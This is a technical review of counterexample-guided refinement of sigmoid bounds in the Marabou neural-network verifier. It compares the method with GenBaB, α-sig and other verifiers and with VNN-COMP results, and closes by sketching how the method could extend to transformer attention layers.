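The first experiment used a shear, which slants the digits, for MNIST and fog for CIFAR-10. For each of the first 100 correctly classified test images, Wu and colleagues started at δ = 0 and raised it in steps of 0.02 until the verifier failed to prove robustness within 20 minutes. They compared three configurations:

- Bound propagation alone, with DeepPoly/CROWN.
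- Branch and bound on a fixed abstraction. Marabou splits the query into cases to treat the ReLUs exactly, but each sigmoid keeps its two initial lines.
- CEGAR, which starts from the same lines and refines them.

The table gives the mean of the largest δ that each configuration proved. The times are mean seconds for the query at that δ.

| Generator and classifier | Bound propagation: δ | Fixed abstraction: δ | Time (s) | CEGAR: δ | Time (s) | Refinement rounds |
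|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1, 1 | 0.104 | 0.139 | 7.8 | 0.157 | 84.1 | 1.5 |
| MNIST 2, 1 | 0.080 | 0.106 | 20.4 | 0.118 | 114.8 | 1.0 |
| MNIST 1, 2 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 16.4 | 0.150 | 120.6 | 1.2 |
| MNIST 2, 2 | 0.081 | 0.112 | 60.8 | 0.121 | 191.6 | 0.8 |
| MNIST 1, 3 | 0.099 | 0.135 | 41.3 | 0.146 | 186.9 | 1.0 |
| MNIST 2, 3 | 0.082 | 0.116 | 75.7 | 0.122 | 163.3 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 1, 1 | 0.219 | 0.273 | 33.5 | 0.287 | 140.8 | 4.5 |
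| CIFAR-10 2, 1 | 0.131 | 0.180 | 13.7 | 0.194 | 112.5 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 1, 2 | 0.176 | 0.242 | 16.0 | 0.253 | 57.7 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 2, 2 | 0.120 | 0.154 | 7.9 | 0.172 | 140.2 | 3.3 |

CEGAR proved the largest mean δ for all ten pairs, but most of the improvement over bound propagation came from treating the ReLUs exactly. This raised the mean δ by 25% to 41%, and refining the sigmoids added another 5% to 13%. The mean gain from refinement was always smaller than one search step. For the first MNIST pair it was 0.018, which amounts to about 90 steps of 0.02 across 100 images. For the last MNIST pair, the total was about 30 steps.

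These gains are larger when measured by the volume of the region. The latent space has eight dimensions, so raising δ from 0.139 to 0.157 makes the volume about 2.6 times as large.

The results vary widely between images. For the first MNIST pair, the standard deviation of δ is 0.058 with the fixed abstraction and 0.057 with CEGAR, each about three times the gain. Both configurations ran on the same images, and the spread mostly reflects how much easier some images are than others, so it alone doesn't make the gain doubtful. How much the gain varies from image to image would be more informative, but Wu and colleagues report only the spread of each configuration's δ.

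CEGAR's mean times are 2 to 18 times those of the fixed abstraction, but each configuration's time is for its own largest δ, so CEGAR was usually solving a harder query. The fixed abstraction also had the full 20 minutes. If it failed because of a spurious counterexample, more time would not have helped, while CEGAR could have used it to add bounds. The published figures do not separate such failures from timeouts.

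Few proofs needed many rounds. On the last MNIST pair the mean is 0.6 rounds, so at least 40 of the 100 proofs at the largest δ required no refinement. Two full rounds add at most 30 + 60 = 90 bounds, for 784 sigmoids. This supports the idea behind the method, that a proof usually depends on the precise shape of only some of the curves. The number of rounds varied more on CIFAR-10. The first pair there averages 4.5 rounds with a standard deviation of 9.2, so at least one image took more than 20.

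### Adding bounds on demand or in advance

The results above use m = 30 and k = 2, the first round's limit on new bounds and its growth factor. Wu and colleagues compared six settings on ten images from the first pair of each dataset. The times are means over the solved queries:

| m | k | MNIST: solved | Time (s) | CIFAR-10: solved | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 10 | 139.5 | 9 | 77.0 |
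| 30 | 1.5 | 8 | 52.4 | 9 | 60.4 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 7 | 39.8 | 9 | 38.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 113.6 | 9 | 55.3 |
| 30 | 2 | 10 | 121.0 | 10 | 100.7 |
| 50 | 2 | 9 | 64.6 | 10 | 82.2 |

A larger m generally means fewer rounds but gives the solver more cases to consider in each one. On MNIST with k = 1.5, raising m from 10 to 50 cut the number of solved queries from ten to seven. The mean time also fell, but this is misleading because the queries that were no longer solved were probably the slow ones.

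Only the setting of 30 and 2 solved all 20 queries. But each query used the largest δ already proved for that image. If those proofs came from the main experiment, the chosen setting had already solved every query, so the comparison favours it. With ten images per dataset, a difference of one or two solved queries is also weak evidence. Wu and colleagues conclude that the best values depend on the benchmark and suggest choosing them adaptively.

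They also tested the opposite strategy, which they call eager, of refining the bounds on every sigmoid before the first call to the solver. Each upper and lower bound had two or three straight segments, with breakpoints spaced evenly over the sigmoid's input range. On the first MNIST pair, the two-segment and three-segment versions both reached a mean δ of 0.137, below the 0.157 reached by CEGAR and the 0.139 reached by the fixed abstraction, which uses a single line on each side of the curve.

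The eager versions proved less than the fixed abstraction on five of the six MNIST pairs. The likely cause is the extra work for the solver, since finer bounds should otherwise make proofs easier. A network with 784 sigmoids starts with 1,568 piecewise-linear bounds, each a possible case split. Going from two segments to three helped on only one of the six pairs. On the last pair, it lowered the mean δ from 0.105 to 0.098.

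This is good evidence against bounding every sigmoid finely in a large output layer, but weaker evidence against eager bounds in general, because evenly spaced breakpoints are a crude choice and Wu and colleagues tried only two levels of detail. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), which also uses Marabou, still takes the eager approach and replaces the sigmoid from the start with straight segments whose error is at most 0.005.

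### Networks made of sigmoids

A second set of experiments used classifiers with sigmoid activations and the usual limit ε on each pixel. Here the starting point was PRIMA, an abstraction that bounds groups of neurons together and is usually tighter than DeepPoly/CROWN. Wu and colleagues took four networks from PRIMA's own benchmarks, with 99 correctly classified images for each, and allowed 30 minutes and 16 processor threads per query. The names of the first three networks give the number of layers and the neurons in each layer:

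| Network | ε | PRIMA: proved | Time (s) | PRIMA with CEGAR: proved | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6x100 | 0.015 | 52 | 106.5 | 65 | 119.5 |
| 9x100 | 0.015 | 57 | 136.0 | 96 | 323.7 |
| 6x200 | 0.012 | 65 | 197.9 | 75 | 260.7 |
| ConvSmall | 0.014 | 56 | 100.5 | 63 | 157.8 |

This is the strongest result for refinement. Refinement raises the total from 230 proofs to 299, starting from a tighter abstraction than the one in the generator experiments. The networks also have sigmoids in several layers, where errors can build up, so the benefit isn't limited to output layers.

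The 9x100 network accounts for 39 of the 69 extra proofs. CEGAR proved 96 of that network's 99 images robust, but only 65 for the shallower 6x100 network at the same ε. The 9x100 network may be more robust, but Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

An unsound bound could also inflate such counts. The published slope table contains a formula that can cut off part of the curve, and it is unclear whether the program used that formula or the correct one from the proof. Searching for violations among the 96 images would be easy and could expose a false proof, but finding none would not show that all the proofs are right.

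The comparison with other groups' verifiers is less favourable. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) had 36 sigmoid queries in 2021. Wu and colleagues removed one for which a standard attack finds a counterexample. Of the other 35, the verifier α,β-CROWN had proved 29 in the competition, VeriNet 20 and ERAN 19. Wu and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN first, then PRIMA with CEGAR on the queries it left open. This combination proved 30, so refinement added one proof, and the mean time rose from 12.9 to 83.2 seconds.

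A combination like this can hardly do worse than its first tool alone, and the result doesn't show how many of the 35 queries CEGAR could solve by itself. Still, the extra proof illustrates how refinement can help when an initial abstraction fails. In the competition, α,β-CROWN stopped before its five-minute limit on every one of these queries, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that it could not make further progress once its abstraction had failed. Later versions of α,β-CROWN can also refine smooth activations.

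On the generator queries, Wu and colleagues compared CEGAR only with their own two simpler configurations. This comparison isolates the effect of refinement well but cannot show how the method ranks against other verifiers.

### What a certified δ covers

Wu and colleagues also used the method to compare types of image alteration. The numbers below are how many of 100 images they proved robust within 20 minutes, for one generator architecture and one classifier per dataset:

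| Dataset | Alteration | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST | blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST | shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

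The same δ can stand for a mild alteration in one row and a strong one in another, because the generator multiplies z by σ(x), which differs between images and between generators. The MNIST classifier may well be far more robust to brightness changes than to rotation, but comparing δ values doesn't establish this.

The certified regions also cover only a tiny part of what the generators can produce. To make a random image, a generator draws each of the eight numbers in z from a standard normal distribution. The chance that one of them lies between −0.157 and 0.157 is about 12.5%, so the chance that all eight do is about 6 in 100 million. Even at δ = 0.5, it is only about 1 in 2,200. These figures assume that δ limits each number separately. If it limits the Euclidean length of z, the chances are lower still. A proof for fog at δ = 0.157 therefore covers only images close to one typical foggy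 version of the photograph.

The generator may also be wrong. Wu and colleagues take the construction from Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, who showed that a generator trained well enough can, with high probability, produce something close to any real altered image from a latent code of limited size. The training may fall short of those conditions. If the generator never produces dense fog, a proof about its output does not cover dense fog. A counterexample may also result from a fault in the generator, which might have distorted a digit beyond recognition. Wu and colleagues suggest inspecting both the generated images and the counterexamples.

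A further experiment compared four ways of training an MNIST classifier, using shear and 500 images for each. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was between 97.0% and 97.9% for all four. The share proved robust at δ = 0.1 differed much more:

- Ordinary training reached 62.4%.
- Invariant risk minimization, which looks for patterns that hold across several training environments, reached 37.0%.
- Adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes, reached 73.8%.
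- Training on images from a learned model of the alteration reached 86.6%.

The second and third classifiers had almost the same accuracy on randomly generated images, 78.7% and 79.5%, but one had half the certified share of the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that the classifier with the lower share is much less robust. This is plausible, but it may also be robust on some of the uncertified images where this was too hard to prove within the time limit. At δ = 0.05, the two certified shares were 91.4% and 91.0%.

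### Later tests

No independent test that isolates Marabou's CEGAR mode appears to have been published since the original study. Robey co-authored that study, and his thesis chapter on the method repeats the same experiments. The *Marabou 2.0* paper by Wu and colleagues reports that the tool came second in VNN-COMP 2023 and scored highest among verifiers that ran without a graphics processor. That result covers many benchmarks, most of them without sigmoids.

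The nearest thing to an outside test is the competition benchmark Dist Shift, which closely resembles the generator setting. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists its networks as having 342,000 to 855,000 parameters, ReLU and sigmoid activations, and 792 inputs, which matches 784 pixels plus eight latent numbers.

Marabou entered this benchmark in 2024, but its team describes the solver as using convex optimization, bound propagation and parallel case splitting, and doesn't mention refinement. Its score there may therefore not be evidence about CEGAR.

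*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 participating tools, and Marabou is not among them. The competition still uses Dist Shift, so anyone could measure the effect of refinement directly by running Marabou on it with CEGAR mode on and then off.

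## How does it compare with other ways to verify smooth activations?

Like the refinement loop, most verifiers for smooth activations start by bounding each curve between two straight lines. When those lines are too loose to prove the property, some verifiers search for better lines. Others split a neuron's range and draw new lines on each part, or work without lines and narrow the intervals of possible values.

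### Tuning the lines

The best linear bound on an activation depends on the rest of the network. On the two-neuron network, sigmoid(x) + sigmoid(−x), CROWN's upper line gave a tighter upper bound than DeepPoly's, 1.055 against 1.342. For a single sigmoid with the same input range, from −2 to 2, DeepPoly's bound is tighter. Its line meets the curve at the right end of the range and gives the exact maximum, 0.881, while CROWN's gives 0.935.

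Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2025), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, therefore leave the slope open and tune it for each query. Their method, α-sig, bounds the sigmoid from above by a tangent α·x + β. Once the slope α is fixed, so is the point where the line touches the curve, and β follows from it:

c = arcosh(1/(2α) − 1), β = sigmoid(c) − α·c.

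Here c is the input at the point of contact, and arcosh is the inverse hyperbolic cosine. Lower bounds use −c in place of c. On the range from −2 to 2, the valid slopes for an upper bound run from 0.105 (DeepPoly's line) to 0.204 (CROWN's line).

The bound on the network's output is then a function of all the slopes. α-sig improves this bound by gradient ascent, and after each step moves any slope that has left its valid range back to the nearest valid value. The resulting slopes give a sound bound after every step. The search may miss the best bound because the problem isn't convex, but Chevalier and colleagues report that it converged smoothly.

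Chevalier and colleagues tested α-sig against α-CROWN, which also tunes its bounding lines, on random networks with four sigmoid layers. In their first experiment, α-sig gave better bounds on all ten networks with 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer, though only by 0.03% to 1.06%. On the ten networks with 5 or 10 neurons per layer, its bounds were worse in eight cases, by up to 31.8%. They attribute this to the loose input ranges that α-sig started from.

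α-sig was also 8 to 360 times faster. The largest ratios come from the smallest networks, where α-CROWN took about 37 seconds whether a layer had 5 neurons or 100. This suggests that much of its time was fixed overhead.

Tuning the slopes can tighten the bound only so far. A valid upper line must lie on or above the curve at −2 and at 0.917, where CROWN's line touches it. At input 0, its value must therefore be at least 0.527, the height of the straight line between those two points. The relaxed two-neuron network can then always reach 1.055 at x = 0, so no combination of straight lines over the whole range can prove y ≤ 1.05. A tighter bound requires bending the line or splitting the range. Chevalier and colleagues study only the first relaxation, not splitting.

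### Splitting a neuron's range

The most developed splitting method is GenBaB, which is part of the verifier α,β-CROWN. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe a loop that starts only if linear bound propagation fails to prove the property:

1. Take an unproved subproblem from a pool. At the start, the pool holds only the original query.
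2. Choose a neuron, and a point p inside its input range from l to u.
3. Create one subproblem in which the neuron's input lies between l and p, and another in which it lies between p and u.
4. Draw new lines around the curve in each subproblem and compute a new bound on the output.
5. Discard the subproblems that are now proved, and return the others to the pool.

GenBaB has proved the property once its pool of subproblems is empty. It handles many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. To save time, it keeps the old ranges of all neurons except those it has split.

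**Where to split.** A ReLU has an obvious splitting point at 0, but a smooth curve does not. GenBaB chooses the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines:

P(p) = ∫ from l to p of (upper₁ − lower₁) dx + ∫ from p to u of (upper₂ − lower₂) dx.

Splitting a neuron's input range away from its middle can give tighter bounds. For a sigmoid on the range from −2 to 2, the tightest pair of bounding lines leaves an area of about 0.219 between them. Splitting at 0 reduces the area to 0.163, and splitting near 1.2 reduces it to 0.151. GenBaB computes the best split points in advance for a grid of possible ranges and stores them in a table. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 55 for a tanh network, and the table can be reused for every later query on the same network.

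GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating the benefit of each possible split, because computing it exactly would take too long. It uses a heuristic called Bound Propagation with Shortcuts (BBPS). During the initial verification attempt, it stores linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's inputs. To evaluate a split, it propagates the output bound back only as far as the split neuron and then substitutes the stored bounds.

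Suppose the property requires h to be positive, and a trial split gives the bound h ≥ 2v + 0.3, where v is the neuron's input. If the stored bound is v ≥ 0.5x − 0.1, with x between −1 and 1, then h ≥ x + 0.1, so the estimated lower bound on h for this branch is −0.9. BaBSR, an older heuristic for ReLU networks, stops the propagation early and ignores the remaining linear terms.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of each part on networks for CIFAR-10 images, with every pixel free to change by up to 1/255. They left out images that plain CROWN could already verify and images for which an attack found a violation. Across four sigmoid and two tanh networks, with 100 images each, these are the numbers proved:

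| Method | Proved, out of 600 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without splitting | 157 |
| Splitting in the middle, neurons chosen by BaBSR | 180 |
| Splitting in the middle, neurons chosen by BBPS | 251 |
| Full GenBaB, with stored splitting points | 255 |

For these activations, the choice of neuron matters far more than the choice of point. Wu and colleagues' refinement loop doesn't rank its neurons. With a ranking like BBPS, the loop could add its first bounds at the neurons that affect the output most, though nobody appears to have tried this.

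The choice of splitting point matters more for curves that bend more often. On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, α,β-CROWN verified 4 of 100 images without splitting. GenBaB verified 60 with its own choice of splitting points and 56 when it split intervals in the middle. Wu and colleagues' slope table doesn't cover sine, because sine both rises and falls.

**VeriNet**, an earlier verifier by Henriksen and Lomuscio, also splits the ranges of sigmoid and tanh neurons. It bounds each activation with lines chosen to minimize the area between them, then passes the relaxed problem to a linear programming solver. If the solver returns a spurious counterexample, VeriNet starts a gradient search from it for a real one, and splits a neuron if the search fails. Both VeriNet and the refinement loop use the spurious counterexample, but in VeriNet it doesn't determine the new lines.

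### A bend or a split

The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of each remedy for a single sigmoid with inputs from −2 to 2. The starting lines are the same as in the two-neuron run. For the split, the tangent in each half touches the curve at the midpoint of that half.

| Bounds | Outputs allowed at input 0 | Area between bounds | Work for the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting lines | 0.329 to 0.671 | 1.366 | one problem |
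| Bent upper bound at 0 | 0.329 to 0.5 | 0.753 | one problem with two cases |
| Bent bounds above and below at 0 | 0.5 only | 0.140 | one problem with two cases |
| Range split at 0 | 0.466 to 0.534 | 0.163 | two problems |

The split tightens both sides, while the first bent bound tightens only the upper side. If the property limits the output from only one direction, tightening the other side may not help. With a bent bound on each side, the area between the bounds is slightly smaller than after the split, because the old lines still apply near the ends of the range.

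After a split, the verifier has to prove the property twice, once for each half, so splitting k neurons can create 2ᵏ subproblems. Bent bounds on k neurons can create as many combinations of cases, but the solver doesn't always have to separate them. It can first replace a bent upper bound with the straight line between its two ends. In the example, this line allows 0.560 at input 0, still much better than the starting line's 0.671. Applying this to both neurons of the two-neuron network lowers the largest output from 1.342 to 1.119 without separating any cases.

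Splitting works better for proving a tight limit on that network. Splitting both neurons at 0 gives four subproblems, two of which contain only x = 0. The other two cover positive and negative x. For positive x, the second neuron lies below the secant 0.5 − 0.190·x, and the first lies below the tangent with the same slope, 0.541 + 0.190·x. Adding the two gives y ≤ 1.041, and the same bound holds for negative x by symmetry. This proves both y ≤ 1.06 and y ≤ 1.05, which took the refinement loop three and five rounds.

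However, a network with two neurons favours splitting. In a generator with 784 output sigmoids, one split improves the bounds on a single pixel, while one refinement round can add bounds to 30 pixels and let the solver choose which bends to separate. Experiments are needed to determine which approach works better on larger networks.

### Results on the same networks

Shi and colleagues ran GenBaB on the four MNIST sigmoid networks that Wu and colleagues had used, and set the published CEGAR results beside their own. The last column gives the number of images for which an attack found no violation, so no sound verifier can prove more than that:

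| Network | VeriNet | CEGAR | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6x100 | 65 | 65 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| 6x200 | 81 | 75 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| 9x100 | 56 | 96 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| ConvSmall | – | 63 | 84 | 92 | 97 |

The CEGAR result for the 9x100 network, 96 proofs, is above the limit. If both groups tested the same network on the same images, at least four of those proofs must be false. Shi and colleagues mark the figure as not fully valid and note that another paper, on testing verifiers, reported the same problem. They don't identify the cause, which could be the faulty slope formula, rounding or a programming error.

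This weakens the best evidence for refinement, because more than half of the extra proofs came from the 9x100 network. On the other three networks, refinement raised the number of proofs from 173 to 203. An error in the program could have affected those results too, although they stay below their limits.

GenBaB verified 246 images on the same three networks, 43 more than CEGAR. Most of that lead comes from better initial bounds, since α,β-CROWN verified 227 without any splitting. The comparison isn't exact, because GenBaB ran on a graphics processor for up to 300 seconds per image and CEGAR ran on 16 processor threads for up to 30 minutes. Shi and colleagues could not test Wu and colleagues' code on their own CIFAR-10 networks because they could not obtain it.

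Splitting added no proofs on the 9x100 sigmoid network or on a tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons. Shi and colleagues think the initial bounds on these two networks were too loose for splitting to compensate. Across all four tanh networks for MNIST, splitting raised the number of proofs from 264 to 277. Wu and colleagues published no results for these four networks.

On a benchmark from electric power planning, α,β-CROWN proved 16 of the 22 provable properties without splitting. Splitting only the ReLUs raised this to 21, and splitting the smooth functions too raised it to 22. As in the generator experiments, most of the gain came from splitting the ReLUs.

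### Narrowing intervals

The solver iSAT uses interval constraint propagation instead of lines. It gives every variable an interval and uses each constraint to shorten its variables' intervals. When no constraint can shorten an interval further, iSAT splits one and continues with one half. If an interval becomes empty, that branch has no solution, and iSAT learns a clause that excludes the combination of bounds responsible.

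The two-neuron query is easy for this technique. The solver looks for an x between −2 and 2 with sigmoid(x) + sigmoid(−x) > 1.06. The second term is at most 0.881, so the first must exceed 0.179. Since the sigmoid is increasing, x must be greater than −1.52, and swapping the terms shows that x must also be less than 1.52. On this shorter interval the second term is at most 0.821, so the first must exceed 0.239, and x must lie between −1.16 and 1.16. Each round raises the lower bound on each term by 0.06. In the seventh round both terms must exceed 0.539, which would require x to be both positive and negative. This proves that the query has no solution without using any lines or splits.

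This works because the sum has only two terms. Suppose instead that a neuron adds 100 sigmoid outputs, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and the query requires a total above 55. Any 99 of the outputs can add up to 59.4, so the constraint doesn't narrow the interval of the remaining one. The solver would have to split many intervals before the constraint narrowed any others. Linear bounds suit such sums better because they record how all the outputs depend on the same inputs.

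Like dReal, iSAT can end without a definite answer. When the remaining intervals are shorter than a chosen width, it reports a candidate solution, which still has to be replayed on the network.

### Reusing work between rounds

GenBaB never returns to a subproblem that it has proved, whereas a refinement loop that starts a fresh solver call in every round may refute the same combinations of cases repeatedly. This repetition is unnecessary because each round only adds constraints, so a combination with no solution in one round can't have one later.

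In the two-neuron run, for example, each neuron has a bend at input 0 after the first round. Since v₂ = −v₁, the solver can immediately refute the combination v₁ > 0 and v₂ > 0. By the last round there are six bends and 64 combinations of cases, and that refutation rules out 16 of them.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) added this kind of memory to Marabou. When the verifier refutes a combination of ReLU phases, it stores the combination as a conflict in a SAT solver, which decides formulas made only of true-or-false variables. At each later step of the search, the solver checks whether the current choices contain a known conflict or force the phase of another ReLU.

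The paper proves that conflicts stay valid when a new query concerns the same network and its input and output regions lie inside the old ones. It reports two speed comparisons:

- To find the largest ε at which a network is robust, Marabou solves a series of queries with different values of ε. Reuse reduced the mean time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of images solved out of 1,000 rose from 160 to 185.
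- For 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, Marabou repeatedly divided the input region. Reuse reduced the mean time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

A round of activation refinement instead leaves the input and output regions unchanged and adds bounds on hidden neurons. The argument about adding constraints still applies, so the method should carry over, but Elsaleh and colleagues tested it only on ReLU networks. They also changed Marabou so that it can add and remove input and output constraints without re-encoding the whole network. A similar change for activation bounds would save the refinement loop some repeated setup.

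Reusing earlier conflicts might help only a little on Wu and colleagues' generator queries, because most of their proofs took only a few rounds and the first solver call has no earlier conflicts to use. Queries that take many rounds would benefit more.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. In 2025 it had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it had eleven teams, some with more than one tool. α,β-CROWN won both tracks, and a new tool, Vibecheck, came second in both. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

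Four of the benchmarks in the regular track contain sigmoids as well as ReLUs. These are the numbers of instances that the four highest-ranked tools and SuperSimple solved, from the tables of Ladner and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dist Shift (altered digits) | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 61 |
| ML4ACOPF (power grids) | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 | 17 |
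| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 | 26 |
| YOLO (object detection) | 72 | 66 | 64 | 50 | 64 | 8 |

SuperSimple is a useful baseline because it only searches for violations and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. On Dist Shift it found all eight violations and proved 53 of the 64 true properties. The other 11 needed more than tuned linear bounds, and six tools proved all of them. Marabou with CEGAR could therefore at best match these tools on Dist Shift.

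None of the 2026 tool descriptions mentions counterexample-guided refinement of activation bounds, but some tools refine in other ways. NNV starts with a coarse analysis of the whole network and repeats it with more precise methods if the proof fails. CORA repeatedly narrows the set of inputs that might be unsafe. NeuralSAT learns from conflicts, much as an SMT solver does. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, as in the previous year.

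The organizers also changed how they check reported violations. They run each input through a reference copy of the network, and the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses the violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. A refinement loop that accepts counterexamples when hidden values match within a tolerance would need to replay them on the network before entering the competition, because an incorrect answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns only 10.

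## Can the method handle attention and multimodal layers?

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many image models, rely on attention layers, which multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. The refinement step for sigmoid and tanh has no rule for these products, because it draws lines around a curve and a product of two variables is a surface. Wu and colleagues write that their framework extends to softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, but they give no construction for it and ran no experiment. As of the 2024 *Marabou 2.0* paper, the CEGAR solver supported only sigmoid and tanh, although Wu and colleagues say there that it can be extended.

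The extension looks feasible in principle, because most operations in attention are linear, convex or concave, and Cimatti and colleagues already have a lemma for products. The large number of products is the harder problem.

### The operations inside attention

A transformer represents its input as a list of tokens, each of which is a vector of numbers. In a text model a token stands for a word or part of a word, and in an image model it usually stands for a small square patch. Affine maps turn each token's vector into three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The layer then computes a new vector for each token i:

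score: s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

weight: p_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_r exp(s_ir)

output: o_i = Σ_j p_ij · v_j

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The second line is softmax. Its weights are positive and add up to 1, so each output is a weighted average of the value vectors. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel with different affine maps. The transformer then adds the layer's input to its output, normalizes the result and passes it through an ordinary feed-forward network.

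| Operation | Shape | What bounds it |
|---|---|---|
| query entry times key entry | surface over two variables | planes |
| exponential of a score | curve that bends upwards | tangents and secants |
| sum of the exponentials | linear | nothing needed |
| division by the sum | a reciprocal, which bends upwards, and a product | tangents and secants, then planes |
| weight times value entry | surface over two variables | planes |
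| layer normalization | squares, a square root and a division | tangents and secants, then planes |

The functions of one variable are easier to bound than a sigmoid because none of them has an inflection point in the relevant range. A general solver's rules for the exponential apply to them directly.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents the first robustness verifier for Transformers. It identifies two difficulties that earlier work had not discussed. "Cross-nonlinearity" arises when both factors of a product vary, and "cross-position dependency" arises because each token's output depends on all the other tokens.

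### A lemma for products

Incremental linearization treats a product much as it treats an exponential. The abstraction replaces x·y with an uninterpreted function, and the solver may return a model in which x = a and y = b but the product is not ab. The lemma that excludes this model comes from the identity

xy = bx + ay − ab + (x − a)(y − b).

The first three terms describe the plane that touches the surface at the point (a, b). The last term is the plane's error, and its sign depends only on whether x and y lie above or below a and b:

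| | y below b | y above b |
|---|---|---|
| x below a | xy > bx + ay − ab | xy < bx + ay − ab |
| x above a | xy < bx + ay − ab | xy > bx + ay − ab |

So xy ≤ bx + ay − ab whenever (x − a)(y − b) ≤ 0, and the reverse inequality holds otherwise. If x = a or y = b, the plane equals xy.

Cimatti and colleagues also have product lemmas that take less computation. For instance, a product is zero exactly when one of its factors is zero, and positive exactly when both factors have the same sign. These lemmas help less in a neural network, where bound propagation has often already determined the signs.

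**The first abstraction.** Bound propagation gives each factor a range, so the pair (x, y) lies in a rectangle. Applying the lemma at the four corners of this rectangle produces bounds that need no case distinction, since the whole rectangle lies in a single quadrant of each corner. If both factors lie between 0 and 1, the bounds are

xy ≤ x, xy ≤ y, xy ≥ 0, xy ≥ x + y − 1.

These bounds allow any product from 0 to 0.5 at the centre of the rectangle, where the true value is 0.25. In general, if the two ranges have widths w_x and w_y, the largest error is w_x·w_y/4. Let s and t be the positions of x and y as fractions of their ranges. The two upper planes are too high by w_x·w_y·s(1 − t) and w_x·w_y·(1 − s)t. Since s(1 − s) and t(1 − t) are each at most 1/4, the product of these two errors is at most (w_x·w_y)²/16, so the smaller error is at most w_x·w_y/4. A verifier that keeps only one of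 the two planes can be wrong by as much as w_x·w_y.

Suppose a query entry x lies between 0 and 1, the matching key entry is y = 1 − x, and the property to prove is that their product never exceeds 0.3. The first abstraction allows a spurious product of 0.5 at x = 0.5. The lemma at (0.5, 0.5) uses the plane 0.5x + 0.5y − 0.25, which equals 0.25 whenever x + y = 1. All other points with y = 1 − x lie in the two quadrants around (0.5, 0.5) where the plane is an upper bound, so a single refinement proves the property.

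The lemma constrains the product much less when the factors rise and fall together. If y = x, all other points on that line lie in the quadrants where the plane is only a lower bound. After the same refinement, the solver could return x = y = 0.51 with a product of 0.51, although the true product is 0.2601. A lemma at that point would still allow a product of 0.52 at x = y = 0.52. The loop could continue this way with hardly any progress.

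**A bent plane.** Wu and colleagues give no refinement rule for products, but one follows from writing xy as ay + (x − a)y. Since y lies between a lower limit y_l and an upper limit y_u,

xy ≤ ay + y_l·(x − a) + w_y·ReLU(x − a),

xy ≥ ay + y_u·(x − a) − w_y·ReLU(x − a).

Both bounds are exact when x = a, for every y. They correspond to the bent line for a sigmoid, with one case for x ≤ a and another for x > a. In the example with y = x, the upper bound at x = y = 0.51 is now 0.265. If a is in the middle of x's range, these bounds and the corner planes together halve the largest error to w_x·w_y/8, as splitting the range of x would.

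The earlier termination argument also holds for the bent planes. Their slopes never exceed the limits on the factors, so refining at one point reduces the error at nearby points. The exponential and the reciprocal also have bounded slopes if the scores have finite ranges. An attention network can therefore meet the same conditions as a sigmoid network, and the argument is still restricted to exact arithmetic and properties that hold with a margin.

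### Counting the terms

Take a small image transformer with 17 tokens and three heads, in which each query, key and value has 16 entries. One attention layer contains

17 × 17 × 3 × 16 = 13,872

products of query and key entries, and equally many products of weights and value entries, for a total of 27,744. It also has 17 × 17 × 3 = 867 exponentials and as many divisions. The MNIST generators of Wu and colleagues had 784 sigmoids in all. With their limits on new bounds, which start at 30 and double each round, a single round could not refine all the products until the eleventh.

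The number of products grows with the square of the number of tokens. ViT-Base, a standard image transformer, has 197 tokens and 12 heads with 64 entries each, which gives about 60 million products per layer.

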